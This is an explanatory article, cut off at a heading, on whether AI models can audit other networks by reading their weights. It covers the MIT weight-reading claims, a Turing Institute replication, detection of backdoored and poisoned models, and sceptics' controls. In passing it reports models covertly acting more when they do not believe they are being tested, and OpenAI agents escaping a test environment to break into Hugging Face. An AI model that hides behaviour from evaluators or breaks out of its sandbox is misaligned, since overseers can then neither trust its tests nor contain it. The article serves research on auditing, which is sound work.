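# Can one AI system audit another by inspecting its weights?

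## What a model's weights are, and what an audit of them would have to show

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Programmers write the code that combines these numbers, and training sets the numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Together, the code and weights determine what the finished network can do. Developers save the weights to disk as a checkpoint, which they can copy and load like any other file.

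An audit of an AI system is a structured check on what the system does and whether it is safe. Outside auditors have mostly sent a system inputs and studied its outputs. Another approach is to examine the system's weights. There are far too many for a person to go through, so the proposal is to have a second AI system, the auditor, inspect the first, the target. In autumn 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, could look at the raw weights of small networks and name the task each had learned. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) then tried to reproduce the result and find its limits in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

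### A network of nine numbers

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (a bias, which also counts as a weight), and replaces a negative total with zero. The output unit does the same to the hidden units' results, without the last step. Here is one choice of numbers:

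$h_1 = \max(0,\ 1 \cdot x_1 + 1 \cdot x_2 + 0)$

$h_2 = \max(0,\ 1 \cdot x_1 - 1 \cdot x_2 - 8)$

$y = 1 \cdot h_1 - 5 \cdot h_2 + 0$

The nine constants in these formulas are the weights. The architecture is the plan for combining them, which sets the number of units, their order, and the rule that negative values become zero. The two hidden units form one layer, and the output unit forms another. The four multipliers in the hidden layer make a two-by-two matrix. Software stores each such block of numbers as a tensor with a fixed shape.

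If the inputs are 3 and 4, the first hidden unit gives 7. The second gets 3 − 4 − 8 = −9, which becomes 0, and the output is 7. Running the network from input to output like this is called a forward pass, and the hidden units' values, 7 and 0, are called activations. Activations exist only during a run and change with the input, while the weights are stored in the file and stay the same.

This network adds. For any two whole numbers from 0 to 8 it returns the correct sum, in all 81 cases. Put in 10 and 1, however, and the second hidden unit comes to life: the activations are 11 and 1, and the output is 11 − 5 = 6. (The weights are hand-picked to produce this fault. Training rarely leaves numbers so tidy.)

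Language models have the same components in a more complex arrangement. One test network in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), tiny by commercial standards, predicts the next character of a text. It has four successive blocks of layers. Each block first mixes information between positions in the text, a step known as attention, and then applies a two-layer network much like the adder, with 384 inputs, 1,536 hidden units and 384 outputs. The block adds the result to its input and passes the sum on. The matrices in these four blocks alone contain about 7.1 million weights. The researchers also had to tell the auditor which rows of which matrix belonged to which part, because a list of weights is close to useless without the architecture, which specifies what multiplies what.

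### Reading, calculating, running

An auditor can read the weights as numbers and judge from them what the network would do. It needs only the architecture and the weights in a form it can take in. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the complete weights of small image-recognition networks, pasted into a fresh session, and had to name the images each network had learned from. The model had no tools, no memory of earlier sessions and no way to run the networks.

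The auditor can instead use code to do calculations on the weights, such as sorting them by size or multiplying one layer's matrix by the next. This requires a programming environment with the weights loaded, but still no forward pass. The auditor of the character-predicting network above had the weights in Python and could analyse them in any way that did not involve running the network or any single layer.

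The familiar way to audit a model is to run it, which doesn't require seeing its weights. The auditor needs a working copy of the model, or a connection to one, and inputs to try. It can observe the outputs and, if the connection exposes them, the activations.

An auditor that can read weights cannot necessarily work out what they compute without running code. *Weight Oracles* (2026) fed the weight matrices of small networks into Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion weights, and trained it to predict the small networks' outputs. On a full block with two matrices, its score levelled off at about 45%. A classifier that ignored the matrices scored 45.1%, because the block adds its result to its input and the input alone allows a fair guess. The language model had learned the same shortcut. It had to answer in a single forward pass, and a model that can write out intermediate steps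 may do better (Claude Opus 5.5 was accurate at local arithmetic on the weights in the image-network test). A few lines of code can compute the outputs exactly, so a result means little unless we know which tools the auditor had.

### Four questions an audit may ask

"Can it audit the weights?" covers several questions of very different difficulty. In rising order, with the adder's answers:

1. What did the developers train the network to do? Add two numbers.
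2. Is anything unusual about it? Yes: a weight of −5 hangs on a hidden unit that ordinary inputs never switch on. An auditor can notice this without knowing what it is for.
3. What exactly is the unusual behaviour? When the first input exceeds the second by more than 8, the output falls short of the sum by five times the excess over 8. A full answer gives both the condition and the effect.
4. Is a given behaviour absent? Suppose the worry is a wrong sum when neither input is negative and the first is no larger than the second. Then $x_1 - x_2 - 8$ is never above −8, the second unit stays at zero, and the sum is always right.

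The last question differs from the other three because the auditor has to rule something out for every input, rather than find something. Here one line of algebra covers infinitely many inputs, but nobody has algebra that short for a network with millions of weights.

How well Astra did in Goworek and colleagues' tests depended on the question. Astra read weights as plain text and ran no code. It identified the game that a small network plays almost perfectly, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so its answers did depend on them. It picked out a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, and one that they had poisoned by extra training afterwards in 7 of 10. With malicious adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour, it was right in 23 of 32 cases. But Goworek and colleagues report that it never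 found the trigger, the input that sets off the planted behaviour, and never described the behaviour. Its results were strong on the first question and decent on the second, but it had none on the third. A suspicion may be enough for someone screening thousands of downloaded adapters, but it would not settle whether a company may release a model.

### Why look inside when one can test

The argument that auditors need to see inside a system goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system known only by its outputs. Tests can find failures but cannot show that there are none. For example, a tester who tried all 81 small sums would certify the adder. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those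 answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

Their example of what an inside view adds is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. From outside, an auditor can only look for signs of pandering in conversations, but an auditor who can see the activations can also check whether they differ between a user who has said they are conservative and one who has said they are liberal. If no classifier can tell the two apart, the chatbot lacks the information it would need to pander. This is much better evidence that it doesn't pander than any number of conversations that show no sign of it, though a better classifier might have found a difference.

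The case for white-box access has grown stronger since 2024 because models now detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed the passages that treated the situation as a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the experiment is hard to dismiss. The access it recommends includes activations, which an auditor can get only by running the model. Inspecting the stored weights goes further, because a model that isn't running can't change its behavior for the auditor.

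Running a model to test it can also do harm. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

However, a model's weights don't show what tools a company connects to the model or who monitors it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that for many risks, procedures and controls like these matter as much as the model. An auditor who could read the weights perfectly would still have to check them separately.

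### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort auditors by how much access they have. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities behind each output. White-box access opens the full system. The auditor can see its weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would shift if a number changed slightly) and can train the model further. "De facto white-box" access falls between grey and white. The auditor's programs run on the developer's machines and can do anything except copy the weights out. The paper treats access to training information separately, calling it outside-the-box access. It covers data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

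Set against the ways of inspecting a target, the levels come out roughly like this:

| | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the target, watch outputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Watch activations | no | some | yes | yes |
| Calculate on the weights | no | no | yes, on the developer's machines | yes |
| Read the weights as numbers | no | no | a small part at most | yes |

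Reading asks the most of a developer, since an auditor that has read every weight has in effect received a copy.

Papers use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's raw written reasoning under black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it under grey-box.

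More access does not always make an audit better, either. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the target each could see, how many queries it had and how large it was. In tests on 1,650 small classifiers, the number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the response to a different input. For detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion weights, access to the first hidden layer opened to the auditor was crucial, but access to further layers was not. No auditor had access beyond activations, so the experiments do not show what the weights themselves would add. The paper also cites an earlier contest in which a team with weights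 and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with query access did not. Because the successful team had both, its success cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

### Who could look inside in 2026

The developer of a closed model sells access to it and keeps the weights. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical white-box investigator is therefore the model's owner, while the typical black-box investigator is a regulator or response team that arrives after an incident. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, with days rather than weeks to use it. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but, as Goyal and colleagues note, could not even query the main model involved.

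Terms of access loosened in the autumn, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. The weights would be harder to interpret without those architectural details.

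OpenAI followed on 16 November by offering four outside assessors access to "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A checkpoint is a file of weights, but two of the assessors will test checkpoints from outside rather than inspect the weights. Apollo's researchers may send queries to checkpoints from the middle of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and METR may sample outputs from them. This access is still valuable because it lets both test more versions of the model. Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the insides of networks, comes closest to white-box access because it will "analyze model internals". Its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement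 looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that nobody has defined Goodfire's "deep access".

So an outsider who wants to test an AI auditor on weights has to use models whose weights are free to download or small networks trained for the purpose.

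## The view that a general-purpose model can read weights directly

Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his co-authors Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab gave small networks of this kind to GPT-6 Astra. They published the results on 2 November 2026 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, and claim in its subtitle that language models "can natively read & write neural network weights". They use "weight-space programming" to mean that a general-purpose model works directly on another network's weights, guided by a description in ordinary language, without a training run.

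Researchers who study how networks compute usually run the network on chosen inputs and record the activations, or train a special model to read the network. Takehi and colleagues argue that an off-the-shelf language model can read the weights without either step. If they are right, an auditor needs only the weight file and the architecture, and doesn't have to guess which input would trigger a bad behaviour. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* compares the task to reading a program rather than watching a computation.

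People can't read a model's weights by looking at them. The Hindustan Times gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as typical weights, and points out that even a specialist who knew what they were would struggle to say what sort of model they came from. The claim that a general-purpose model can read them is easy to check because, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, Takehi and colleagues put the full logs online, including their prompts, Astra's replies, the code it ran and the networks it edited. Astra used code for much of what the post describes, including a much-publicised repair of a small language model, but in three of the reading tests it had only the numbers.

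### What Astra had in front of it

One test uses networks that play simplified versions of four old video games. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and in Pong, it returns the ball to an opponent. Pac-Man takes place in a maze, and in Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. Takehi and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network plays repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to a higher score. They then gave Astra each network's weights and asked which game the network played. Astra could not run code or the network.

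The game board is a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The network receives five versions of it, called channels, which mark the player's piece, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. That makes 500 inputs. Two hidden layers of 32 units follow, then five outputs, one for each move. With a bias for every unit, the count is

$(500 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 5 + 5) = 17{,}253$

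The prompt did not name the game, but it disclosed a good deal else. It told Astra what each channel stood for, and the first layer's weights correspond directly to positions on the grid. So 16,000 of the 17,253 numbers came with an address, such as "obstacle, third row, seventh column". Astra still had to work out from the numbers which parts of the board mattered to the network and why. (Critics reply that a simple plot of the first layer would tell a person much the same.)

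Astra identified all four games, as RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra виправила іншу нейромережу* also reported. Four out of four slightly overstates the result, because Goworek and colleagues note that Astra called the Freeway network "Frogger", a similar game about crossing a busy road.

Someone picking at random among the four titles would get them all right once in 256 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A more serious possibility is that the rest of the prompt revealed the answers. A small grid with channels for rewards and obstacles suggests a miniature arcade game, and language models are trained on many descriptions of such games. Takehi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the weights shuffled within each matrix. Shuffling moves the numbers from the positions where training left them, but keeps the same numbers, the same matrix shapes and the rest of the prompt. An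 auditor that reads the weights should then fail, while one that guesses from the rest of the prompt should do as well as before. The control can show that the auditor's answer depends on where the numbers are, but not how deeply it reads them.

The test with shapes used small diffusion networks, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Astra correctly named the shape the network draws in all 3 cases, although the picture appears only after repeated forward passes and Astra could not run any. Goworek and colleagues, who repeated this test, do not give the wording of its prompt, so the chance of guessing correctly is unknown. If the prompt offered a circle, a triangle and a square to choose from, that chance would be one in three in each case.

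In the remaining test, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a failing control policy, a network that steers a system by turning readings of its state into actions. Astra had to find the fault in the policy's roughly 172,000 weights, and it fixed the policy by changing 3.5% of them, or about 6,000 numbers. A working repair is better evidence than the correct name the other tests required, because arbitrary changes to thousands of weights would be very unlikely to fix the policy. But Astra was told that there was a fault to find, which an auditor who receives an unfamiliar model doesn't know.

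### The Turing Institute's replication

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began work the day after the post appeared and gave themselves three days. They showed each of the post's four game networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times, and each model named the game correctly in all 12 runs. On three shape-drawing networks, Astra was right in 9 of 9 runs and Opus 5.5 in 8 of 9. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

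A model from another company does nearly as well, so the result does not depend on something peculiar to Astra. It is narrower than "12 of 12" suggests, because there were only four networks. Repeating the question shows that a model answers consistently, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on a fifth network. The Turing team also trained networks for three other games, and on those Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code for the replication, and nobody has independently reviewed it. The networks and logs are now public, so future models may have seen them in training, and the same test will be less informative each time someone repeats it.

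*WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models read, fix and write weights, gives this view some support. It isolates the models and limits how many weights they may edit, so that they can't reach an answer by trying thousands of changes. Under these rules, models wrote working control policies from scratch, and the paper concludes that language models can translate a description in words into the geometry of a network. It also calls the ability "in its infant phase". The models could not yet make a precise repair to a large language model, or compress one, without doing serious damage elsewhere.

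### Turning a network back into a program

Saying that a network plays Breakout is much less specific than predicting what it will do on a given board. The Turing team's most detailed result is a prediction of this more specific kind, about a network that Astra had written.

Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra to write the weights of a Breakout player in a single reply, without tools. This network was a little larger than the ones in the reading test, with 600 inputs, six outputs and 20,486 weights. It scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training, though Goworek and colleagues think the training was badly tuned. Their own three attempts with Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was reciting a network it had seen, they asked for players for a mirrored Breakout and an upside-down one, neither of which exists anywhere else. Those networks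 averaged 515, while the one for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version.

A network that Astra writes looks nothing like a trained one. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in its Breakout player differ from zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first hidden layer do anything. The weights into the second layer run from the hundreds up to 1,000, which turns its units into switches. An invented example shows why. Let $d$ be 1 if the ball is going to land to the left of the paddle and 0 if it isn't, and let a unit compute

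$h = \max(0,\ 1000 \cdot d - 500)$

The unit outputs either 500 or 0, and 500 outweighs any small number that the next layer adds to it, so the unit acts like an "if" statement in a programming language.

If a network is a program written in weights, it should be possible to translate it back, which programmers call decompiling. The experiment went like this:

1. Goworek and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to work in separate folders. Each had the network's weights and architecture, the rules and source code of the game, and a description of the inputs and outputs. The task was to write a Python program that behaves like the network.
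2. Both models could use Python to analyse the weights in any way they liked. They could not run the network, or any single layer of it, on an input, and they could not simulate the game.
3. Each model worked out what the six active units compute, and they agreed. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.
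4. Each wrote this down as a program. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and 37,000 tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model produces), and Astra took about four minutes and 9,000 tokens.
5. The researchers then ran both programs against the network. In all 49,189 game states they tried, each program chose the same move as the network. Over 1,000 complete games the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9.

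The account also matched the design Astra described when it wrote the network. In a harder version, the researchers told the models nothing about the game, and the programs still reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation. Both models worked out that the inputs formed a 10 by 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

The method also worked on networks that played badly. Goworek and colleagues had Opus 5.5, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and the older Claude Opus 4.5 each write a network to play Breakout. The networks scored 336, 14 and 1 respectively, and the decompiled programs matched all three in every state tested, including their mistakes. This is more encouraging for auditing than the success with Astra's network, because an auditor wants to know how a model goes wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol could also decompile Astra's network, although it couldn't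 write a good one itself, so decompiling networks like these seems to be no harder than writing them.

Neither Opus 5.5 nor Astra found any connection between the bricks and the network's choice of move, and the bricks do not affect it. In a network this sparse, an auditor can prove that a behaviour is absent. If every path from the brick inputs to the output passes through a weight of zero, no arrangement of bricks can change the move, including those nobody has tried.

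This result depends on the network having been written rather than trained. A network trained by reinforcement learning for the same game uses nearly all of its weights, so an auditor can't start by discarding 96% of them. Their median size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9, so there are no switches to find. The Turing team did not report decompiling a trained network, and the models whose safety people worry about are trained. Even the written networks show a hint of the difficulty. The decision units in Astra's network always switch fully on or off, so the programs match it even on boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5 used weights of about 3 for the same purpose, and its network translates exactly into rules only for boards that can occur.

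The auditors could use Python to do calculations on the weights, so this was not reading in the sense of the game-naming test either. They were told not to run the network, but no technical barrier prevented them from doing so. Another AI agent later checked and found that neither model had run it. The decompilation is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose model can understand a network without running it, but weaker evidence that it can do so by reading numbers alone.

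### How the ability grew

Goworek and colleagues ran the reading tests on older models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The last column shows the shuffled control where they reported one.

| Model | Correct on intact weights | Correct on shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | mostly guesses: "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 28 of 29 | not reported |
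| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12 of 12 games, 8 of 9 shapes | chance |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 12 of 12 games, 9 of 9 shapes | chance |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 games | 2 of 12 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 11 of 12 games, 4 of 9 shapes | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 of 28 games and shapes | 4 of 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 games | 17 of 116 |

Anthropic's models went from guessing to being nearly perfect at reading weights in eight months. The ability to write weights came later. In July 2026 Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but when it had to write a strategy as network weights, the network scored 31. Astra was the first model whose networks scored half to two-thirds as much as its programs.

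The open-weight models are about a generation behind, and their results show why the shuffled control is necessary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on 39% of the intact networks and 29% of the shuffled ones, a difference that means little with so few runs. When shown shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%. As an auditor, it would give a confident answer whether or not there was anything to read in the weights.

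Qwen3.8-27B has a similar score on intact weights, 38%, but only 15% on shuffled ones, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap that size over this many runs. The model gets some information from the weights, but too little to be reliable. For Breakout and Pac-Man, it picked the right game clearly more often than the most common wrong answer. For Freeway, the right answer and the most common wrong one were about level, and for Pong the wrong one was slightly ahead. The programmer Simon Willison had reported that this model, running on his laptop, could identify the game networks. Goworek and colleagues' 132 runs suggest that a few tries would not have shown how often it fails.

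Kimi-K3.1-Pro comes closest to the commercial models. It made only one mistake on the games, identifying Pac-Man as Sokoban, which is also set in a maze. On the shapes, it recognised the circle every time and the triangle once in three runs, but never recognised the square. A model that is good at reading one kind of network may therefore be poor at reading another that is about as simple.

Nobody outside the companies knows where the ability came from. Goworek and colleagues suspect the later stages of training, when developers improve an existing model at particular tasks. Their evidence is indirect. A model built from scratch often splits text into tokens in a new way, but twelve short texts produced identical token counts in GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The counts also matched across Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This suggests that the newer models in each group may not have been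 built from scratch. The researchers think that practice on long coding tasks may have taught the models to break a problem into parts and keep working on it. If so, the ability is a by-product of that training, and it may keep growing even if no one aims for it.

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who took no part in the work, told the Hindustan Times that the ability likely emerged only because Astra's training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing. One episode in the post fits this explanation. When Astra used code to analyse small language models, it found the parts that copy earlier text by using a published method that Takehi and colleagues had never mentioned to it. If Barez is right, Astra would still be useful as an auditor, but "natively" would be the wrong word for how it reads weights, and it would probably do worst on networks unlike any that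 people have already analysed.

### Auditing without running the model

The first use Takehi and colleagues propose for weight-space programming is "auditing without evaluation". An AI agent would look through a model's weights to find "hidden problems or capabilities without ever running inference", meaning without running the model. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, which a model can't do if nobody runs it.

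Their post does not test this. Goworek and colleagues list backdoor detection among the claims that the MIT researchers did not test, and the Turing team later tried Astra on poisoned language models. The networks in the post are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the Hindustan Times.

In the post's closest equivalent to an audit, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two language models and asked which one was sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports that Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone. It could tell once the researchers let it inspect the models' attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier piece of the text and exist only when the model runs.

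## The view that such reading is shallow

Sceptics would have predicted Astra's failure with the sycophantic model. They think a language model can interpret the weights at a network's input and output, because those weights connect to things with names, such as squares on a board, pixels or categories. In their view, it understands little of the computation in between and fills in the rest from what it remembers about similar networks. Such an auditor would do well on familiar toy networks but could be confidently wrong about others.

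### A heatmap in three lines of code

The day after the MIT post appeared, Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argued that a smart human researcher could have done everything Astra did. For the game networks, he showed how. Take one of the 500 inputs, say "moving object, fourth row, seventh column". It has 32 weights, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. Square them, add them up and take the square root:

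$n_i = \sqrt{w_{i,1}^2 + w_{i,2}^2 + \dots + w_{i,32}^2}$

The result, $n_i$, measures how strongly the first layer can react to that input. Repeating the calculation for all 500 inputs gives five 10-by-10 grids of numbers, one for each channel. Colouring each cell by its number produces a heatmap. Goedecke's code for this takes three lines.

Goworek and colleagues drew the same maps. In the channel for the player's piece, Breakout's paddle appears as a row and Pong's as a column. Pac-Man's map shows the corridors of the maze, and Freeway's has a vertical band up the middle where the chicken crosses. Goedecke thinks that someone shown the untitled maps would immediately recognise at least three of the four games. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News disagreed that the games were obvious, and Goedecke replied that this probably reflected unfamiliarity with toy networks and the games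 people choose for them. If so, recognising a game from its map also requires some background knowledge.

Astra could not run code in this test, so it had to extract the information it needed from 16,000 numbers by reasoning alone. Goedecke calls this "superhuman mental mathematics, not superhuman AI research".

The picture is there because of how training adjusts weights. At each step, the change to the weight between input $i$ and hidden unit $j$ depends on its gradient,

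$\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i\,\delta_j$

where $L$ is the error that training tries to reduce, $x_i$ is the value of the input, and $\delta_j$ is how much the error would change if the unit's total changed slightly. An input is 1 if the object is in that cell and 0 if it isn't. Breakout's paddle never leaves the bottom row, so the paddle inputs for all the other rows are always 0. Their gradients are then 0 too, and their weights stay at the small random values they started with. Only the cells where the paddle appears get larger weights. As Goworek and colleagues point out, each map is close to a record of where one kind of object turned up during training.

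The map is therefore a better description of the game than of the network playing it. Squaring the weights also removes their signs, so a network that moves the paddle towards the ball could have the same map as one that moves it away, and an auditor needs to tell the two apart.

### Three games that Astra had not seen

To test whether Astra reads more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games, Whac-A-Mole and two variants of their own design. They kept the board, channels, five moves and network size from the MIT experiment, trained each network for a billion steps, and showed each one to Astra three times with the original prompt.

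In this version of Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine fixed holes. The player walks to a mole and whacks it by choosing the "do nothing" move. The player must also avoid bad moles, which end the game. Astra found the three-by-three pattern of holes, realised some of them held something dangerous, and named the game in all three runs. But it thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The whacking move has the lowest bias of the five moves, and Astra took it for one the player avoids.

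The next game is Space Invaders with the roles reversed. The player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, which patrols the bottom row and fires upwards. Astra described a player that moves down and sideways through moving hazards to reach a moving target at the bottom, which is almost exactly right. It also reported that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing, because the asteroid can't climb. It never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time, the name it had given to Freeway in the MIT test.

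The last game is a shooter in which the player is stuck on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots at targets above and below. In two runs, Astra took the targets for things to catch and compared the game to Asterix, another old video game. In the other run, it reasoned that if the player never leaves its row but "up" and "down" have strong, specialised weights, those actions must do something other than move the player. It described "a two-directional shooting gallery", labelled this an inference, and gave it 64% confidence. Astra never discovered that a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player from behind.

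Astra's mistake about Whac-A-Mole is more serious than its mistake about where the bullets come from. The bullets' origin is a fact about the game, and a network that only dodges them may contain no trace of it. But a network that plays Whac-A-Mole well has to choose "do nothing" when it stands on a mole, so its later layers should contain that rule, and Astra got it wrong in every run. Astra can combine the layout with the weights for the moves, which goes a step beyond the heatmap, but it did so in only one of three attempts at the shooting gallery. Goworek and colleagues observe that the mechanics Astra missed are the kind of behaviour an audit would need to catch.

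### Satellite photos read as animals

The charge that an auditor fills gaps from memory rests mainly on *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, by Nazmus Sakib Ahmed. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights on five datasets and gave their weights, rounded to three decimals, to Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools. The prompt gave the layer structure and described the input as a 32-by-32 colour image, but did not name the dataset or its categories.

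These are convolutional networks. Their first layer slides three-by-three-pixel filters across the whole picture, so none of its weights belongs to a particular place, and a heatmap like Goedecke's would show no layout. Opus 5.5 had to use other clues, and it handled many of them well. One network had stopped training after three steps. During training, such a network keeps running averages of how much its activations vary. The averages start at 1 and retain 90% of their previous value at each step, so after three steps $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of the starting value is left. Opus 5.5 saw values near 0.73 and correctly concluded that training had lasted about three steps. In the 12 sessions Ahmed tallied, scripts checked 164 items that Opus 5.5 had quoted from the weights, and 162 were right.

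Its conclusions about the pictures were much less reliable:

| Pictures the network learned from | Opus 5.5's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos of vehicles and animals | CIFAR-10, in both runs | 90–92% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in both runs | 80–85% |
| Cats and dogs | right once; once CIFAKE, a set of real and AI-generated images | 30–35% |
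| Fast food | CIFAR-10, in all three runs | 45–60% |
| Satellite photos of six kinds of land | CIFAR-10's animal photos | 70% |

Food did not come up in any of the sessions on the fast-food networks. But those networks may have contained little information about food. They classified only 53% to 58% of test pictures correctly, and in one of them about 96% of the first layer's weights were still within their initial range.

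The satellite network was right on 99.57% of test pictures, so poor accuracy can't explain the mistakes Opus 5.5 made about it. Opus 5.5 correctly found a feature that responds to green and pushes the network towards output 4, but it called that output "frog" when it stands for trees. It also noticed a strong link between the outputs for buildings and roads, and decided that they were cat and dog. In both cases it measured something real, then gave it a label from a collection of pictures it already knew.

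When Opus 5.5 did try to follow signals through the middle of a network, it usually followed only a few. In one session on cats and dogs, it used 10 of 78 hidden units to work out which part of the picture mattered. It reported that the evidence was strongest in the top row and weakened steadily towards the bottom, which it took as a sign of heads and ears. When Ahmed repeated the calculation with all 78 units, the evidence peaked in the second of the four rows.

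### Moving the labels

When Ahmed asked Opus 5.5 what each output of a CIFAR-10 network stood for, it placed all ten categories correctly, and it did so again on a network with unusual layer sizes. But CIFAR-10 has a standard order, with airplanes at output 0, automobiles at output 1 and so on, so an auditor that has recognised the dataset can list the categories without finding any of them in the weights.

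Ahmed therefore renumbered the outputs. The vehicles normally sit at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and the renumbering moved them to places where the standard list has animals:

| Output | Standard category | Category after renumbering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | bird | airplane |
| 4 | deer | automobile |
| 5 | dog | ship |
| 7 | horse | truck |

Changing the order of the outputs didn't affect how the network processed any picture or how accurate it was. Opus 5.5 found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, which shows that it was reading the last layer. It then claimed that the groups matched the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of categories that it interpreted. For instance, it identified automobile and truck as deer and horse. It noted that "cat" and "dog" seemed to be opposites, which is odd for CIFAR-10, but didn't raise the possibility that someone might have changed the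 order.

One auditor might follow wheels and wings from the pixels to the outputs, while another might recognise CIFAR-10 and recite its list of classes. Both would get ten out of ten on the ordinary network, but this control separates them. After the renumbering, the first should still find vehicles at outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, while the second will call them animals, as Opus 5.5 did. Opus 5.5 had explained the limitation in a session on the ordinary network: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

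Shuffling the weights can't separate the two this way, because it destroys what either would read. But it does show what an auditor answers when there is nothing left to find. After Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each block of weights, the network classified 7.78% of pictures correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Opus 5.5 again answered CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

This reply was partly reasonable. Opus 5.5 was half as confident as it had been about the intact network, reported that the split between vehicles and animals was gone, and admitted that its guess relied partly on CIFAR-10 being the most common collection. Ahmed's scoring rules count the answer as a pass. But if Opus 5.5 answers "CIFAR-10" about noise, and about fast food with similar confidence, then the same answer about a real CIFAR-10 network is weak evidence that it has understood the weights. It also failed to notice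 the scrambling and still claimed to see signs of natural colour photos. The sign it cited appeared in 3 of 16 filters in the trained network and 2 of 16 in the scrambled one. An auditor with this habit might describe a tampered model as the ordinary model it most resembles.

### Which of the MIT results are solid

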